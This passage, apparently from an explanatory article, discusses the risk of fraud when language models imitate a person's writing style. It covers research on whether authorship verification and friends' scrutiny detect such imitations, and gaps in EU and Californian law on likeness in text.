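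Iofinova and colleagues think the threat of fraud through personalized models is credible enough to act on now, but they concede that researchers still have to measure how much personalization adds. It may add little, since fraud was common before anyone could copy a style by machine. Cryptographic signatures could prove who sent a message, but Iofinova and colleagues reply that few people use them, and that an acquaintance with access to the victim's phone could sign a false message anyway.

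Some evidence suggests that existing defences limit the harm. In Zeng and Nini's tests, simple prompted imitations generally failed authorship verification. In a study by Wellyanto and colleagues, friends noticed exaggerated habits in the machine that imitated the lead author. The researchers suggest that such flaws may act as a "natural brake" on undisclosed impersonation.

This is only partly reassuring. Verification can help clear someone's name after a dispute, but hardly anyone runs it on an incoming text. Friends who weren't looking for an impostor would probably notice less, and a fraudster can profit even with a success rate far below that of Shi and colleagues' best imitation.

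### What the law protects

Laws on digital likeness mainly protect faces and voices. When Iofinova and colleagues reviewed several of them in early 2025, the European Union's AI Act defined deepfakes as image, audio or video content, which leaves out text. A separate rule in the Act requires AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest to be disclosed as artificial. Iofinova and colleagues describe this rule as a ban on copying someone's writing style in such text, but it does not mention style. Under either reading, the rule does not cover a forged private email.

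They found similar gaps in the United States. A California law, AB 2602, covered AI replicas of a person's voice or image but not of their writing. Another, SB 942, required providers with more than a million users to offer a tool for detecting AI-generated content, so it might not cover a model that someone downloads and modifies. A federal rule prohibited posing as a representative of a business, which gives little protection to someone whose friend or relative is being imitated. Some of these laws may have changed since.

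Using an imitation to obtain money or ruin a reputation can still break ordinary laws against fraud, harassment or defamation, but people lack a clear right to object to the imitation itself. Such a right would be harder to define for text than for faces, because thousands of people write in lower case and overuse the same emoji, while a face usually belongs to one person. A broad right over style could also restrict parody.

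Wellyanto and colleagues propose a procedure modelled on copyright takedown notices, in which people could file "identity infringement" claims to have unauthorized clones removed. This might work for a bot that uses someone's name on a public website, but it wouldn't help with a model on a private laptop, which the person it imitates may never discover.
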